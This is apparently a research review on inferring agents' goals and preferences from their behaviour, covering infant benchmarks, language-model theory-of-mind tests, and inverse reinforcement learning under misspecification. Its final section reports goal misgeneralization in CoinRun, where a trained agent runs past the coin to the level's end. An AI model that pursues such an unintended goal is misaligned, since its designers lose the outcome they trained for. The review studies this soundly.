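Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked. In two experiments, with 24 and 48 infants, they looked longer when the agent went to the other object after the objects had swapped places. Both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049), but the second experiment followed a plan registered in advance. Infants also looked longer when an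 agent kept to an old detour after the barriers had changed.

Another task changed the layout more. The objects appeared in different places throughout, and the barriers also moved before the test. In both endings, the agent went to the object it did not usually choose. Barriers enclosed its usual object in the first ending, but the agent could have reached that object in the second. Only the second ending conflicts with the agent's preference, but infants looked at both for about the same length of time.

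The infants passed when objects swapped places among unchanged barriers and when barriers changed around a single object. But they gave no sign of using a preference when the barriers changed and the agent also had to choose between objects. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have taken the rearranged grid for a different place, and so had no reason to expect the agent to want the same thing there. The infants may also have been surprised that the object was now out of reach.

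The networks' surprise didn't resemble the infants' looking times. A baseline that rated every ending equally surprising came closer to the infants (an error of 0.143) than any of the networks did (0.297 to 0.492). This comparison favours the baseline, since the infants showed no clear difference in four of the six tasks. The task with swapped objects is a fairer comparison, because the infants had a clear expectation there. None of the networks matched it, even though they had trained on thousands of episodes and the infants had only eleven months of ordinary experience and the eight trips shown before the test.

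### A solution with the planner built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different kind of program, a version of inverse planning, that scored 99.7% on the preference task. The program estimates how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves. For each trip, a planner works out how an agent with a given goal would walk through that grid, and the program updates its estimates using Bayes' rule.

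Suppose the program starts by treating every preference between a blue and a red object as equally likely. After the agent goes to the blue object on all eight of its trips, the program calculates a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90% that the agent will choose blue next time. When the objects trade places, this probability stays the same, and the planner uses the new map to find the new route.

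The program also scored 99.7% on the task with the enclosed object, because it removes unreachable objects from the agent's options and divides their probability among the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave this program an exact description of each scene and hand-written rules for what every action does, which contributed a lot to its scores. The networks had to learn from video. The program also considers only preferences between objects, so it can't mistake a preference for an object for a preference for a place, as one network did, but it also can't detect a real preference for the left side of the grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such models take more work to build, especially for realistic environments.

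The program doesn't have a full reward model either. Distance affects the route it predicts but not which object it predicts the agent will choose, as long as the agent can reach both. Suppose the agent from the hall that gets 1 per step in the café and 0.7 in the library has always gone to the café. The program would predict the café just as confidently when the café is five steps away, although the agent would then go to the library. The preference task can't reveal this, because a program can pass it by assuming that the agent habitually goes to the same object.

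### A language model in two equivalent worlds

A large language model can answer questions about almost any situation described to it, without hand-written rules. But it may have learned separate patterns for different topics instead of a single model of how people's wants lead to their actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small worlds that have the same logical structure.

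In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o reads what the character believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and predicts which container he will open. In MovieWorld, the character is at a film festival where one screening starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is action, romance or both. Every question about fruit has an exact counterpart about films, with a longer wait replacing the longer walk.

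Within each world, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that took account of beliefs, desires and costs, as people do. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its answers in one world predicted its answers to the same questions in the other. They also asked it to infer what the character believed or liked from his action.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds |
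| --- | --- |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |

An observer that reasons about both worlds the same way should score close to 1. GPT-4o did worst at inferring desires, which an observer needs to carry over into a new layout.

The third study tested, within one world at a time, whether GPT-4o's inferences fitted its own predictions. For example, if the character walks to the basket and GPT-4o infers that he likes apples, it should also predict that he will walk to the basket when it is told that he likes apples and everything else is the same. GPT-4o could pass this test even if its inferences weren't sensible, as long as they matched its predictions. It was not fully consistent in either world. It also failed a stricter test, which used Bayes' rule to calculate what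 it should have inferred given its own predictions. This is a problem for transfer because an inferred preference is useful in a new layout only if the observer's predictions depend on it.

However, the experiment changed the subject matter, which is harder for the observer than a change of layout. When the doors in the hall swap, the café stays the same, but in MovieWorld the observer has to treat waiting for a film like walking to a basket. Waiting and walking may not be equivalent, since a person might cross a room for an orange but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a romance film.

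The questions may also contribute to the low correlation for desires. The character has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't. In five of the nine possible combinations of beliefs about the two containers, he should open the box whatever his tastes are. His choice is then no evidence of what he likes, so the right answer is always the same and any variation in GPT-4o's answers is noise.

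In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They expect other language models to have similar problems, but their results don't show whether the much newer models of 2026 do.

### Giving the language model part of the job

One response is to split the inference between a language model and an ordinary program. One version is LAIP, from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025). The language model lists possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each of them. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference after every action.

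In the main test of LAIP, an agent walks between rooms to choose a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. It heads towards the Japanese restaurant, gets close enough to see that it is closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. Out of 20 possible explanations, LAIP gave this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the language model LAIP was using, gave it 1.2% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP's figure fell to 0.3%. Across ten routes, LAIP's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

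A more open-ended example followed a simulated office worker, Alice, through four meals. She ate what she really liked at only one of them, because illness or a lack of options led her to eat something else at the other three. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food. The language model on its own gave them 5% and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food.

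LAIP can therefore separate what an agent likes from what was available, which an observer has to do before it can predict the agent's choices elsewhere. But Gelpí and colleagues didn't test whether LAIP could predict those choices. They varied which restaurants were open but kept the rooms in the same places, and LAIP only had to infer what the agent preferred.

### Training with a planner and working without one

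Inverse planning can be too slow for a robot that has to help somebody in real time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use the slow calculation only in training. A small language model watches someone's actions and proposes several possible goals, with a probability for each. It then receives a score:

score = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gave to goal i. The first term is larger when the model gives more probability to goals that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. The second is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals. The program doesn't need to be told what the person really wanted. In grid worlds, a planner calculates how likely the actions are under each goal, and in household tasks another language model estimates it.

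The score is highest when the model's probabilities match Bayes' rule. Suppose two goals are equally plausible beforehand, and the observed actions have a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Bayes' rule gives the first goal 75%, which scores −0.51, while giving it 100% scores −0.80. After training, the model produces its probabilities directly, without the planner.

Zhang and colleagues tested the household version in simulated apartments that weren't used in training. A helper guided by the trained model, which has about 4 billion parameters, sped up the other agent's chores by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. The speedup was 17.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4% with GPT-5.2, both run without extended reasoning because the helper had to act quickly. When the trained model could propose only one goal at a time, its speedup fell to 10.3%, so keeping track of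 its uncertainty helped. With 12 human participants instead of simulated agents, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 23.4% with Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This shows that skill at inferring goals can carry over to new apartments. But the helper inferred the goal afresh in every episode, so the result doesn't show that it can carry over what it learned about a particular person. Testing that would require the helper to watch someone set the table in one apartment and then predict what the same person would do in another.

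### Agents as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the agent the same and changed the environment. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the agent's behaviour, such as one that patrols counterclockwise or one that searches for green blocks. It does not infer a reward or a goal. ROTE gives more weight to programs that fit the agent's actions, and predicts by running the best ones.

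In the transfer test, ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps in one grid and then predicted ten of its actions in a different grid, using the same programs with the same weights. It was more accurate than a cloning network, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning. But ROTE was less accurate than it had been in the original grid.

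The agents in this test followed ten scripts that Jha and colleagues had written, so their behavior did come from the kind of script ROTE looks for. People are less regular, but when human players acted out the same scripts, ROTE predicted their next move about as well as human observers did overall. The human observers were much better at predicting moves in some tasks, including goal-directed ones such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. That comparison didn't involve a change of grid.

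A program can describe either a preference or a habit. In the hall, "walk to the café" and "go through the left door" both fit the agent's behaviour in layout 1, and neither is clearly the shorter program, so writing the explanation as code doesn't settle whether the agent has a preference or a habit.

### How much does the planner add?

On the swapped objects, the program with a planner beat the best network by 99.7% to 48.3%. It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the planner, because the program also received an exact description of the scene. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. In their system, LIRAS, a language model reads the rules of a game and writes the formal description that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to write by hand, and a planner uses it to infer the player's goal. Ying and colleagues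 also ran a version without the planner, in which the same language model wrote the description and then judged the goal itself.

The player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, collecting keys to open doors on the way. Ying and colleagues showed people the same scenes under different rules. In one scene, the player heads for a blue key in the far corner and ignores closer ones. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that the player wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, so people rated A and B about equally likely. The table shows how closely each system's judgements correlated with people's.

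| Rule | LIRAS | LIRAS without the planner | OpenAI o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| A door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| A key can be reused | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A key opens a door of a different colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |

The planner helped under every rule, and most under the strangest one. Weaker language models seem to fall back on the usual rule that a key matches its door. GPT-3.5's judgements also correlated negatively with people's on a similar puzzle in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023). But even without a planner, o3, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, did about as well as LIRAS, except when keys were reusable. The advantage of a built-in planner may therefore shrink as language models improve.

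These puzzles test whether an observer can take new rules into account when it infers a goal, but they don't require it to remember a goal from one maze and use it in the next. A planner has an advantage there because it can apply an old preference to a new layout as soon as it has a description of the layout. A network like ToMnet has to learn from examples how agents behave when things move, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark shows that it can do very poorly when the test combines things it learned separately.

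A planner is less useful when the agent isn't planning. On Jha and colleagues' scripted agents, AutoToM did worse than ROTE in both the original and the new grids. An agent that patrols counterclockwise isn't trying to reach any particular place, so an observer that explains every move by a goal will attribute false goals to it and carry them into the next layout.

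## What happens when the observer misunderstands how the agent decides?

Suppose somebody swaps the café and library doors overnight, so the agent's map is out of date. The agent wants the café, so it goes left and ends up in the library. An observer who assumes that the agent knows about the swap will conclude that it wanted the library. This error is called misspecification, which means that the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses.

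The observer can't discover the mistake by collecting more data from the same layout. With α at 0.5, a café lover with the old map goes left 90 times as often as right, and so does a library lover with a correct map. Even after the observer watched a thousand visitors with the same tastes and the same old map, both explanations would fit equally well. If somebody then corrects the map, the visitors go right, but the observer still expects them to go left. It will keep predicting the library in later layouts, and if it tries to help by choosing a door for the visitors, each of them loses 9.

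### Errors that show only after a change

Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways an observer can misunderstand an agent's decisions in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they just wanted a walk. The observer can also be wrong about what the agent is able to do. If the café door is locked and the observer doesn't know it, someone who prefers the café but goes to the library instead will seem to prefer the library.

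An observer who chooses whichever explanation best predicts the agent's behaviour may still infer the wrong preferences. Suppose somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100. An observer who understands the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it, might be right on only 98. Choosing by predictive accuracy would then favour the first explanation, and nobody would notice the mistake until a shortcut to the goal opened and the person took it.

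Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that looking more closely at people's behaviour would favour the right explanation, because people work differently when they have a goal. They find this reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted the next word better than models that included grammatical structure.

They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational agent would do it on day 1 or never, because waiting gains nothing. After six days, an observer that assumed Alice was rational apart from random mistakes was very confident she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, this observer attributed the whole sequence to random mistakes, and its belief about how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. An observer that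 allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, never became confident that she didn't care.

Even an explanation that predicts behaviour well everywhere can be wrong about what the agent values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. The explanation that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many circumstances, but he may be addicted, and someone who wants to help him shouldn't keep offering him cigarettes.

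### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy p(R). The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

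Here are five explanations of an agent that goes left in layout 1, with what each implies for layout 2:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants | Predicted door | Door a helper would choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans for the best outcome | The café | right | right |
| Plans for the worst outcome | To avoid the café | right | left |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | To go left | left | left |
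| Takes the smallest immediate reward | To avoid going left | left | right |
| Goes left regardless | Nothing | left | either |

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Applying the planner to the reward in any explanation that fits gives the policy, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But "goes left regardless" is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations, as are the two about immediate rewards.

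The opposite explanation, that the agent hates the café and chooses whatever is worst by its own preferences, is about as simple as the right one because it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than these degenerate explanations. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the account would contain choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. They acknowledge that this part is a conjecture, but the problem of the opposite explanation doesn't depend on it.

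Simplicity depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language the right explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and claim their result only for languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the degenerate explanations are also fast. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate explanations in the table, but an observer could still combine them, using one in half of all situations and another in the rest.

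People infer each other's preferences every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, such as what counts as a reasonable mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them will be enough to infer preferences.

Examining how the agent reasons could also help the observer infer what it wants. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think his hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter him and think it is stronger. She makes the same choice either way, but in one case she calculates from the cards and in the other she reads Bob's confidence. An observer could also wait until she knows Bob's hand, which works like a change of layout, but this works only if she would then act on what she wants.

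The theorem is a bigger problem for helping the agent than for predicting what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. The opposite explanation correctly predicts that the café lover goes right in layout 2, and its predictions would be correct in every other layout too. Watching the agent in more environments therefore can't rule it out, although doing so resolved most of the ambiguity for an observer with the right model of choice. A helper who believed the opposite explanation would lose 9 in both layouts.

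A helper that assumes nothing about the planner can only hedge between possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy. In the hall, a helper who knows that one room is worth 1 more per step than the other, but not which one, can limit its expected loss to 4.5 by tossing a coin to choose between them.

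### How much error the standard models tolerate

Most algorithms avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong that assumption can be before the observer infers the wrong reward. They start with an easy case, in which the observer uses the inferred reward only in the environment where it watched the agent.

Suppose the observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning a soft-optimal agent that follows the exp(αQ) rule. By their Theorem 56, the observer still identifies the best policy if the agent's most frequent actions are exactly the best ones and the agent takes every action some of the time. An agent meets this condition if it takes the better of two doors two times out of three, no matter how much better that door is. The observer will correctly infer which door is better, but will infer an advantage of about 1.4 whether the true advantage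 is 1 or 100.

If the observer needs to rank all policies correctly, Theorem 57 allows only one kind of error, a wrong temperature. The temperature is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices, which α controls. If α is 0.5 and the observer thinks it is 1, odds of 90 to 1 suggest that the left door is worth 4.5 more instead of 9. The observer then infers that the café gives 0.5 per step instead of 1. This is harmless in layout 2, because halving the reward and doubling α cancel out, and the observer still predicts odds of 90 to 1 for the right door. But the error would matter if the right door also had a known toll of 6. The café is worth 9 to the agent, so it pays, while the observer thinks the café is worth only 4.5 and predicts left. (Theorem 59 gives the same result for the entropy-regularized agents discussed earlier.)

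Theorem 58 shows that an observer who assumes strict optimality has no margin for error about how the agent decides. The observer assumes that the actions the agent uses are the best ones and that all others are worse. If an agent that normally goes left takes the right-hand door by accident once in a thousand trips, the observer has to conclude that both doors are equally good. Even a strictly optimal agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how it ranks the policies it never uses, except in trivial environments.

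False beliefs are a harder case. The agent with the old map is soft-optimal, but for the wrong transition function. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models tolerates any error, however small, about the transition function or discount factor the agent uses. For some true rewards, the observer can end up no closer to the truth, measured by STARC distance, than if it had concluded the agent was indifferent to everything.

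Like the transfer theorems, these are worst cases, and small errors usually do less damage when rewards are ordinary. Suppose each door in layout 1 leads to the wrong room 1% of the time, and the agent doesn't know. It acts as though the left door were worth 9 more, but it is really worth only 8.82 more. An observer who assumes that the agent knows would overestimate the café's reward by only 2%.

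Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of choice is safe from small disturbances in behaviour. Their proof relies on almost indifferent agents, whose slight preferences are easy to reverse. The result seems less alarming because these agents would lose little from such a reversal.

### Learning what the agent believes about its actions

If people are wrong about what their actions do, the observer can try to learn their beliefs first. This is the approach of Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They use the usual equation for a soft-optimal agent:

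Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The average is over the next states s′ that the agent expects. An observer normally assumes that these expectations are correct and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead have the observer solve for the expectations by watching the agent do tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The observer then uses those expectations to infer the reward in a new task. In layout 2, for example, the observer could ask the agent to deliver a parcel to the café. If the agent goes left, it must think the café is on the left, so when it goes left while choosing its own destination, it probably wants the café.

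Observing one known task may not be enough to infer what the agent believes its actions do. If the observer has only seen the agent heading for one place, it could explain all of the agent's behavior by supposing that the agent thinks every action leads there. Observing several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the agent expects only outcomes that some action could really produce.

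In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward of a user with false beliefs, but learning the beliefs first made accurate inference possible. Learning the beliefs and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning them in sequence, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The method also worked with real people, though on a different problem. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. They steered as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The program learned this slower version of the game. For each key press, it worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower version, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that result in the real game. With this help, participants landed successfully more often and crashed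 less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that people act on mistaken beliefs that a program can learn. But the program helped them in the same game and never had to infer a reward, so only the simulation tested reward inference. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same while the observer learns them, but an agent that expects coffee and finds bookshelves will probably update its map.

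### When the observer misjudges the agent's patience

An observer can also get the discount factor wrong without noticing. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the café and 0.7 per step in the library, which is one step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, it walks four steps to the café but not five. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.8 can explain the same behavior by giving the library a reward between 0.41 and 0.51, and will then correctly predict that the agent switches to the library when the café is five steps away.

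Now suppose both rooms are one step away, but the café closes after five steps and the agent gets nothing from then on. The café is worth 3.7 to the agent and the library 6.3, so the agent goes to the library. The observer calculates that the café is worth 2.7 and the library at most about 2, so it predicts that the agent will go to the café.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how often such errors matter. They simulated experts with the same reward but different discount factors, then searched a fine grid for discount factors that could explain the behaviour. With two experts in a toy environment, every pair of discount factors they tried could explain both experts perfectly, each pair with its own reward. A perfect fit therefore didn't show that the observer had the right discount factors. About 40% of those rewards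 generalised badly to new tasks, with an error above 0.5.

With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this environment and in two others. Each new expert adds an equation per state and action but only one unknown value per state, plus a discount factor, so wrong assumptions eventually lead to contradictions. Varied data can therefore expose a misspecified model as well as reduce the ambiguity in the reward. This requires the experts to share a reward. If they don't, an observer who finds no solution can't tell which assumption is wrong. Yao and colleagues also had the experts' exact policies for this search, and with a finite sample several wrong discount factors might fit well enough.

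### Inferring knowledge and preferences together

An observer who isn't sure what the agent knows can estimate its beliefs and tastes together. Suppose the observer thinks that a café lover and a library lover are equally likely, and that there is a 30% chance that the agent missed the swap, whichever it prefers. After seeing the agent go left in layout 2, the observer should put the chance that this is a café lover at 30%, the same as the chance it gave to the agent having missed the swap. Seeing the agent go left doesn't help the observer tell whether the agent missed the swap, so it needs other evidence of what the agent knows, such as whether the agent could see through the door.

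In *POPKI*, Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses this kind of evidence. A physics engine computes which objects the agent could see from each position in a three-dimensional scene. The model combines this with a planner and Bayes' rule to infer what the agent knows and likes. It then calculates how surprising the agent's next choice is.

To test it, Chen and colleagues showed 84 adults animations in which an agent repeatedly approached one of two objects. In some, the agent could see both objects throughout. In others, a barrier hid one object from the start, or came down after the agent had seen both. Both objects were visible in the final scene, where the agent chose either its usual object or the other one. People rated how surprising each choice was, and Chen and colleagues measured how much more surprising the new choice was than the usual one, on a standardised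 scale:

| What the agent could see earlier | Extra surprise at a new choice |
| --- | --- |
| Both objects | 1.92 |
| Both at first, then only one | 1.54 |
| Only one object | about 1.0 |

People were therefore less inclined to infer a preference when the agent hadn't known that it had a choice. The model's results correlated with theirs at 0.85. The correlation was 0.38 for a version of ToMnet, 0.19 for GPT-4o and −0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the last two are well behind the language models of late 2026. Judging by the p-values, the correlations rest on only about 25 data points, and much of the 0.85 may come from the gap between the agents that had seen both objects and those that had seen one. The model also didn't reproduce the smaller difference between the top two rows, perhaps because it doesn't allow for forgetting.

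The model assumes that the agent plans rationally given what it knows, and it needs an exact description of the scene. The only beliefs it represents are whether the agent knows an object exists. The agent with the old map knows about both rooms but is wrong about how to reach them, so the model would need a richer account of beliefs to cover this case.

### Learning the agent's biases from data

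If the observer doesn't know which mistakes to expect, it could try to learn how the agent plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

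Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents on a grid. Some agents were overconfident about where their moves would take them, while others were too cautious, looked only a few steps ahead, or gave in to nearby temptations. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the method needs extra assumptions. One is that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily in each new layout, but still allows the opposite explanation, in which the agent consistently pursues the worst outcome.

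To rule that out too, Shah and colleagues tried two options. The observer can assume that the agent is close to optimal and start from a near-optimal planner, or it can learn the planner from tasks whose rewards it knows, as Reddy and colleagues do to learn the agent's beliefs. Both options need information that isn't in the behaviour. Even assuming that the planner is the same across tasks is a strong assumption, since people may be overconfident about deadlines but not about doors.

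Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent was often the better choice. The network was a value iteration network, a design from 2016. A newer design might change this result, but it would still need the same assumptions.

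A bias can be useful to an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with a hole in the ground and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's choice reveals its preference. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational agent would miss this information and probably infer something false.

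### Limits on the damage

Some of the transfer guarantees described earlier survive a wrong model of the agent, in a weaker form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let ε_mis stand for the largest difference in value between what the agents do and what they should do, judged by any reward the observer considers possible. With K observed agents, the error ε̂ in their guarantee becomes

ε̂ + 2Kε_mis

More data reduces ε̂ but not ε_mis. The guarantee divides the whole sum by a number that is small when the training environments are similar, so similar environments magnify every error in it, including the agents' mistakes. Villin and colleagues likewise add an error term proportional to the agent's suboptimality, which applies, for instance, when the observer has the temperature wrong. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows.

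*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives a bound that grows with the difference between the dynamics used to learn the reward and the dynamics in which the program has to act. One term divides the square root of that difference by (1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, this multiplies the square root by 1,000.

Such bounds are most useful for agents who lose little by their mistakes. The café lover with the old map loses about 9 by going left in layout 2, so ε_mis is at least 9. With two observed agents, the extra term is at least 36, and the division then makes it larger. A helper could lose at most 9 in the hall, so the guarantee is true but gives the observer no useful information.

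## Can an observer tell a misread goal from a changed one?

Suppose an observer has watched the agent go left in layout 1 and concluded that it likes the café. Somebody swaps the rooms, the observer predicts "right", and the agent goes left. At least four explanations fit:

- The observer misread the reward, and the agent just enjoys the left door.
- The observer misread the agent's beliefs. The agent still wants coffee but has an old map.
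- The agent's tastes have changed, and it now prefers the library.
- The agent goes left out of habit, whatever that leads to.

Three more observations can separate them. In each, the doors stand open, so the agent can see which room is where.

| Explanation | Layout 2 again | Back to layout 1 | Layout 2, toll of 12 on the left door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the left door | left | left | right |
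| Wants the café, had an old map | right | left | right |
| Now wants the library | left | right | right |
| Goes left out of habit | left | left | left |

Returning the agent to layout 1 distinguishes a change of taste from the other three explanations, under which the agent should do there what it always did. The doors need to be open so that the agent can see the rooms have been swapped back. Otherwise, a café lover who knew only about the first swap would go right in layout 1 and look like a library lover.

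A habit of using the left door and a reward for using it produce the same behaviour without the toll, but the toll lets an observer tell them apart. An agent that gets a reward of 9 for using the door shouldn't pay 12 to use it. A soft-optimal agent with α at 0.5 would still pay about 18% of the time, so the observer needs to see several trips.

Animal psychologists have a similar test for habits. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman devised a cross-shaped maze. In one of his tasks, described in *Place vs. Response Learning*, the food stays in one arm wherever the rat starts. In another, the experimenter moves the food so that the same turn always leads to it. In a later version, described in *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, the experimenter trains an animal to find food by turning right and then releases it from the opposite arm. An animal that learned the place now turns left,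 and one that learned the turn turns right again. In the hall, the observer could let the agent in from the far side, so that the old left door is on its right.

### How many changes of taste to allow

If tastes can change before every trip, an observer can explain any sequence of choices by some sequence of tastes, but can't predict anything.

One remedy is to assume as few changes as possible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm to find the rewards that explain the behaviour with the fewest switches. Suppose the agent goes left five times in layout 1 and then right five times. An indifferent agent would produce this sequence once in 1,024 tries, while a soft-optimal agent whose preference reversed halfway would produce it about 90% of the time. The reversal could have come at any of nine points, but even after dividing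 by nine to account for this, the evidence favours a single change over indifference by about 100 to 1.

An observer who assumes one fixed reward would conclude from the same ten trips that the agent likes both rooms equally. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) criticizes standard inverse reinforcement learning for merging several goals into one reward in this way. Its method uses a small neural network with a memory to track when the goal switches, so a switch can depend on accumulated experience, such as fatigue or a full stomach. The experiments suggest that both animals and artificial agents switch abruptly between goals.

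### CoinRun from the observer's side

The best-known failed prediction of this kind comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which in training is always at the far right, next to a wall.

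An observer who watches the agent reach the coin again and again in these levels can't tell whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end, because both goals predict the same behaviour in every level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for.

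The designers had chosen the training reward, so they knew more than an ordinary observer. That knowledge didn't help, because training was as ambiguous for the agent as the agent's behaviour was for the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a set of training environments as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in all of them. An agent trained in those environments may pursue the unintended goal in others.

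#### Why the success rate misleads

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moves and jumps to the right at random got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes rather than from seeking the coin.

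Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that pursued the coin, and it succeeded only 71.70% of the time. An observer who only counted coins would need about 80 levels, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the original agent wasn't a coin-seeker like this one. Watching what the agent does after it misses the coin is much quicker. In one level, the original agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the coin-seeking agent went back for the coin.

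The coin-seeking agent was built using a proprietary algorithm that looked at 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person then chose between them from a pair of pictures. A cautious version that skipped this choice and pursued the average of both rewards got the coin 65.42% of the time.

#### Which explanation fits?

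The agent's reward can't have changed between training and testing. Its network had stopped learning and had no memory of earlier levels, so it would respond to the same picture in the same way.

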